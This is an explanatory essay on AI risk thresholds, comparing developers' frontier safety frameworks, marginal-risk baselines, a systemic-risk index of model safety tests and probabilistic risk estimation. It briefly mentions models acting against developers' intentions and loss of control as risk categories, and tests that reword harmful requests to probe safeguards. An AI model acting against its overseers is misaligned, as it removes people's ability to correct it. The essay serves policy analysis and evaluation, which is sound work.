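Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A *risk threshold* is the maximum acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A *capability threshold* is an ability, such as giving workable instructions for a biological weapon, that requires extra safeguards in any model that has it.

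Developers use capabilities as a stand-in for risk because capabilities are much easier to measure. A company can test a model's knowledge of virology directly. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to build a biological weapon, how skilled they are, and how well society would cope with an attack. Governments hold some of this information and companies hold the rest. There are also few past incidents to learn from.

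A model's capabilities can be a very misleading stand-in for its risk. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. If someone makes one attempt every ten years, the model adds 0.002 successful attacks a year. If there are 20 attempts a year, it adds 0.4, which is 200 times as many, even though tests of the model would give the same results in both cases. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely this was. Neglecting likelihood can make a capability threshold too strict. A threshold can also become too lax if the number of attackers grows after the company sets it.

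### Informing decisions without determining them

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds anyway and use them to set capability thresholds. The company first decides how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, which traces the paths from a capability to a harm. Finally, it sets its capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the risk threshold. From then on, it bases its decisions mainly on capability tests.

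This has two advantages over picking capability thresholds directly. A company can measure the risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, so it is less likely to accidentally accept far more risk in one area than in the other. Like any limit set in advance, this also leaves the company less room to excuse an awkward estimate afterwards.

However, they argue that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. The estimates are too unreliable to support a strict rule, and one would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. A company that crosses a threshold could instead be required to tell its board or a regulator, who might have a veto, or to run further tests with outside evaluators. A company might also keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, because the capability brings large benefits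 or because the company has good reason to distrust the estimates.

The duty to tell a board or regulator is a much better safeguard than the company's own discretion, because it applies whatever the company thinks of the estimate. A company under commercial pressure could easily persuade itself that the benefits are large or the estimates poor.

A more valuable activity can also justify a higher risk threshold. Many regulators copy their limits from other industries, but these limits vary enormously. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Maritime regulators borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths, using company revenue to measure the benefits. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of a scientific advance.

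### Tolerances without probabilities

At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve policies that developers had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Total scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

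None of the twelve companies expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Some gave only the severity. OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI set its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. Neither stated what probability of such harm it would accept. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms.

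Companies can fairly answer that nobody can estimate these probabilities well, but they can still set a tolerance, because that is a value judgement rather than an estimate. A company can decide that it would accept at most a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths without knowing whether its model meets that limit. In Jones's calculations about economic growth and extinction, the tolerable risk ranged from about 2% to over 90% depending on the assumptions about value, so not stating a tolerance can conceal a very large disagreement.

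Stelling and colleagues scored the companies' published policies, not their practices. A company that made careful internal estimates but published a policy with little detail would score badly, while one that broke detailed promises could score well. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped the developer G42 write the policy that came third. They assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

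The law may also discourage precision. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own published framework. This gives companies a reason to follow their frameworks, but also to write them in vague terms.

### Where benefits enter

Developers and regulators differ in whether a model's benefits can count in favour of releasing it. The table gives a simplified comparison.

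| Framework | What leads to a restriction | How benefits enter |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Estimated risk exceeds the acceptance criteria | Not part of the test |
| Meta (2025) | The model would uniquely enable a listed catastrophe | Only below the limit |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability without sufficient safeguards | Only once safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind | The model reaches a critical capability level | By overall judgement |
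| Anthropic (2026) | The company judges the risk too high | By overall judgement |

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Ziosi and colleagues explain that the code requires signatories to compare their risk estimates with acceptance criteria and to leave a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that miss a capability, improvements after testing, and users who get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it, or else hold back or withdraw the model. Estimates can be numerical, such as a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, or verbal, such as "unlikely" with "high" impact. This comparison does not include benefits, but a developer that thinks its model is valuable may propose looser criteria.

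Meta's framework lists catastrophic outcomes, and a model reaching a threshold leads to decisions such as "do not release" or "stop development". Meta also assesses benefits, but these can affect the decision only for models below the thresholds. To reach a threshold, a model has to "uniquely enable" the outcome, so a model that makes an attack much easier could stay below it if attackers could carry out the attack another way.

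OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying a High model and during the development of a Critical one. It also expects the same capabilities to bring some of AI's greatest benefits. The framework doesn't allow those benefits to make up for weak safeguards, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so the people who judge the safeguards may be influenced by how useful the model is.

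A release in November 2026 shows how closely risk and benefit can be connected. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI gave this model, which finds and exploits security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said that its researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity, and that it had helped them develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. Such findings can help defenders fix software or help criminals attack it. OpenAI's choice was much like the panel's option B, and the Critical rating led to restricted access instead of a ban.

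OpenAI has also added checks that depend on more than a capability level. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and who can use it. The company has introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. It has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. In August, the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

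Google DeepMind links capability levels to security measures, but says only that it "may" use many of its safeguards. For the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, it calls its capability levels exploratory and sets no acceptance criteria. Google's company-wide AI principles of 2018 were more explicit about benefits. Under these principles, where there was a material risk of harm, Google would proceed only if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler and colleagues call this a very vague risk threshold, because much depends on how Google applies it.

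Anthropic has moved furthest from a fixed limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". The company also weighed risks against benefits in defining its deployment standards. Anthropic (2026) announced a third version of the policy in February and had reached version 3.4 by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published Risk Reports, external review and a roadmap of safety work.

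*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, acknowledges that Anthropic has moved away from "hard commitments". The post adds that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. Anthropic later clarified that it can still pause development whenever it thinks that is appropriate. This is a weaker safeguard than a limit on risk, because no level of risk obliges the company to pause.

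GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. But GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and notes that Anthropic's new reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Koessler and colleagues, also writing at GovAI, had wanted risk thresholds to play a larger role as estimates improved. Anthropic's reports don't replace a limit set in advance, though they may give outsiders more reasoning to examine.

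### Risk compared with what?

Many developers consider only *marginal risk*, the amount a model adds to the risk that already exists. Koessler and colleagues recommend this for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, provided that companies measure the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

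Suppose a rival's open release of a similar system already creates a yearly incident risk of 0.018. If the panel also releases its system openly, the total risk rises to 0.02, four times the panel's limit of 0.005. But the panel's release adds only 0.002, so it would meet the limit if the limit applied to marginal risk. With a loss of 50 units, the expected value of open release is 0.9 − 0.002 × 50 = 0.80 using marginal risk, compared with −0.10 using total risk. The 0.80 is higher than any possible score for vetted release, which can't exceed its benefit of 0.6.

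For a single decision, the marginal figure is the right one for an expected-value calculation. The rival's 0.018 stays the same whichever option the panel chooses, so it can't affect which one is best. But the rival can use the same argument, and Koessler and colleagues warn that each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a related problem with the baseline. Some developers compare a new model with human performance or with the world at an earlier date, while others compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline moves with each release, the total risk can grow without anyone exceeding a limit. For example, if ten successive releases each add 0.002 to the risk, the total increase is 0.02, four times the panel's original limit.

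This has already affected companies' rules. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, since its contribution to the risk would then be small. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports a similar clause at OpenAI, which applies only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI's condition is better than none, but checking it requires an estimate of overall risk, which developers lack.

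A fixed baseline would at least make a slow increase in risk visible. Developers could report the risk added since a set date as well as the risk added by the latest model. They would still have to agree on the date and on how to count models that several companies release at about the same time.

### The Systemic Risk Index

Even without probabilities, researchers can combine the results of many safety tests. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) built a public index that rates AI models on the four systemic risks in the EU Code: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public test sets. They reworded each item, changed its tone or framing, asked the model to reconsider its answer, and placed the request in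 a simulated workplace with documents and pressure to comply. Higher scores mean safer behaviour.

Users can view an average of the results or a "worst case", which takes a model's lowest score on each item and then averages those minimums. Switching to the worst case lowers the 18 models' scores by between 14 and 37 points. These four models illustrate the difference:

| Model | Average | Worst case | Fall |
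|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.85 | 73.09 | 14.76 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.35 | 50.28 | 22.07 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.31 | 49.28 | 23.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.42 | 35.83 | 36.59 |

The last three have almost the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is far lower. The worst case matters for deliberate misuse because an attacker whose first request fails can rephrase it.

Some of the fall would occur by chance, though. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each version of a request safely, its average score would be 90, but its worst-case score across five versions would be 59, because it would answer all five safely only 59% of the time. Adding more versions would lower the worst-case score further, even if the model stayed the same. Worst-case scores are therefore a fair comparison only between models tested on the same number of versions, and even then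 a persistent attacker could achieve a worse result.

The rewording can also change the request. A human reviewer judged that 83% of 96 sampled rewordings preserved the original harm, but for manipulation the figure was only 67%. Some low scores may therefore reflect a different request.

The index also averages scores across different dangers. In one view of the dashboard, Anthropic's overall score of 73.5 is the simple average of 85.7 for weapons, 73.3 for cyberattacks, 75.4 for loss of control and 59.8 for manipulation. A good result on weapons can therefore make up for a poor one on manipulation. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers' frameworks usually judge each risk separately and rarely explain how to reach an overall verdict. In particular, it is unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

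### Adding capability to the score

Users of the index can also make a model's general capability count against it. If *s* is the safety score and *c* is a capability score from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the combined score is

*s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

where *w* is a weight from 0 to 1 that the user sets with a slider. At 0.5, the formula gives the geometric mean of safety and "incapability". Here are two invented models:

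| Model | Safety | Capability | Score at *w* = 0 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 80 | 60 | 80 | 56.6 | 40 |
| N | 50 | 20 | 50 | 63.2 | 80 |

Model M behaves much more safely, but N ranks first when *w* is above about 0.40. This is a reminder to regulators that a harmful answer from a highly capable model may do more damage than one from a weak model. A regulator with limited time might reasonably examine M first.

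The regulator can't conclude from the ranking that N is less likely to cause harm, because that also depends on how many people use each model, what they want from it and what other safeguards exist. The ranking also doesn't establish that either model is safe enough to release, since no score on the scale corresponds to an acceptable level of risk.

The score is even less useful for weighing risks against benefits. Capability only lowers the score, although it also produces most of a model's benefits. At *w* = 1, a model that can do nothing gets the highest possible score. A regulator who wants to consider benefits has to assess them separately.

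The formula can also rank models differently from expected harm. Suppose *s* is the percentage of requests a model answers safely and the damage from each unsafe answer is proportional to *c*. M's expected harm is then 0.20 × 60 = 12 and N's is 0.50 × 20 = 10, which agrees with the ranking at *w* = 0.5. If M's safety score rises to 85, its expected harm drops to 9, below N's. But its combined score rises only to 58.3, still below N's.

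A change of scale can alter the ranking here despite the geometric mean, because 100 − *c* has no natural zero. Its zero depends on what level of capability counts as 100 on the index. If Artificial Analysis halved every capability score, M would score 74.8 and N 67.1, so M would rank first even though neither model had changed.

Emmerson and colleagues present the dashboard as a way to inspect evidence, not as a certificate of safety. They asked 21 people to explore it and then fill in a questionnaire. Twenty said they understood what the scores meant, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. A regulator could avoid much of this confusion by setting *w* to 0, looking at each risk separately and using low worst-case scores to decide what to test next.

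### Estimating real probabilities

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is meant to supply the figures that capability tests leave out. Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible outcomes. Ziosi and colleagues describe how Wisakanto and others (2025) adapted such methods to AI. Wisakanto's team traces paths from capabilities to harms and from harms back to capabilities, and considers how misuse or widespread adoption could amplify the damage.

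Murray and others (2025) proposed a more numerical procedure. Analysts choose representative attack scenarios and break each into steps with quantities they can estimate. They first estimate these quantities without AI, then use test results to judge how AI would change them, and combine the results into an overall estimate. Researchers have applied the procedure to nine kinds of cyber risk.

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt 10 ransomware attacks a year, in which they try to lock a victim's files and demand payment. If 5% succeed and each success costs $1 million, the expected loss is 20 × 10 × 0.05 × $1 million, or $10 million a year. If an AI model enables 15 attempts per group and an 8% success rate, the expected loss rises to $24 million, so the model's marginal risk is $14 million a year. Unlike a capability score, this figure can be compared with a risk threshold in dollars or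 with the money the model saves its users.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If experts think AI could lead to 12 to 20 attempts per group and a success rate of 6% to 12%, the total loss could range from $14.4 million to $48 million, and the added loss from $4.4 million to $38 million. A company that reported only the $14 million would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

The weakest step is usually estimating a real success rate from a test result. A model may solve hacking exercises in a laboratory without helping criminals much, because they lack access to the target or have trouble collecting the money. It may also help them in a way that no exercise measures. Ziosi and colleagues add that analysts can't be sure they have included every important path to harm, and that loss of control over AI has no relevant historical record. They also point out that harms such as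 discrimination are hard to express as a probability and a severity.

Breaking a risk into stages can make the estimate harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate stages of a biological attack: the idea, acquiring the agent, producing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. An expert who sees only one stage can't easily adjust the total to get a preferred answer. But small errors multiply across stages. If experts overestimate the chance of success at each of the five stages by 20%, their combined estimate is about 2.5 times the true value. The overall chance would rise by the same factor if AI really made success at each stage 20% more likely.

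These methods can improve the probability estimate in the release panel's formula, and perhaps the estimate of physical or financial damage, but they can't determine how heavily to weigh a death against a scientific discovery.

### Belief, disbelief and ignorance

Where the evidence doesn't support a single probability, analysts can report how much they don't know. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed instead stating belief (the support for a claim), disbelief (the support against it) and ignorance (what the evidence leaves unsettled) separately. In the usual mathematics for such *confidence triplets*, the three numbers add up to 1.

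Suppose two teams assess the claim that vetted release will lead to a serious incident within a year.

| Team | Belief | Disbelief | Ignorance | Range for the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.001 | 0.005 to 0.006 |

The lowest probability that fits a triplet is the belief, and the highest is the belief plus the ignorance. Both ranges have a midpoint of 0.0055, so the teams would look identical in a report that gave only that number. But if the limit is 0.005, the first team's risk could be far below the limit or twice the limit, and more testing might show which. The second team already has good evidence that its risk is at or slightly above the limit, so better safeguards would be more useful than more tests.

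A panel given a triplet still needs a rule for acting under uncertainty, such as the worst-case or Hurwicz rule. If the panel applies its limit to the highest probability, it rejects the release on both teams' figures, but if it applies the limit to the lowest, the release passes easily on the first team's figures. The panel also needs to assess severity and benefits.

Triplets are also hard to check. If a developer reports an ignorance of 1 for every claim, every range runs from 0 to 1, so no outcome can prove the developer wrong and the reports are useless. To reward both honesty and effort, a regulator would have to ask what evidence could reduce the ignorance and whether the developer had tried to get it.

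Combining several experts' judgements is also difficult. Suppose one expert investigating an incident assigns a probability of 0.99 to a leak and 0.01 to an outside hacker, while another assigns 0.99 to a dishonest employee and 0.01 to an outside hacker. Dempster's rule, a standard formula for pooling such judgements, keeps only the explanations that both experts consider possible and rescales their probabilities to total 1. The outside hacker therefore gets a probability of 1, although both experts thought this explanation very unlikely. When experts disagree this strongly, a developer should show their separate judgements to whoever makes the release decision.
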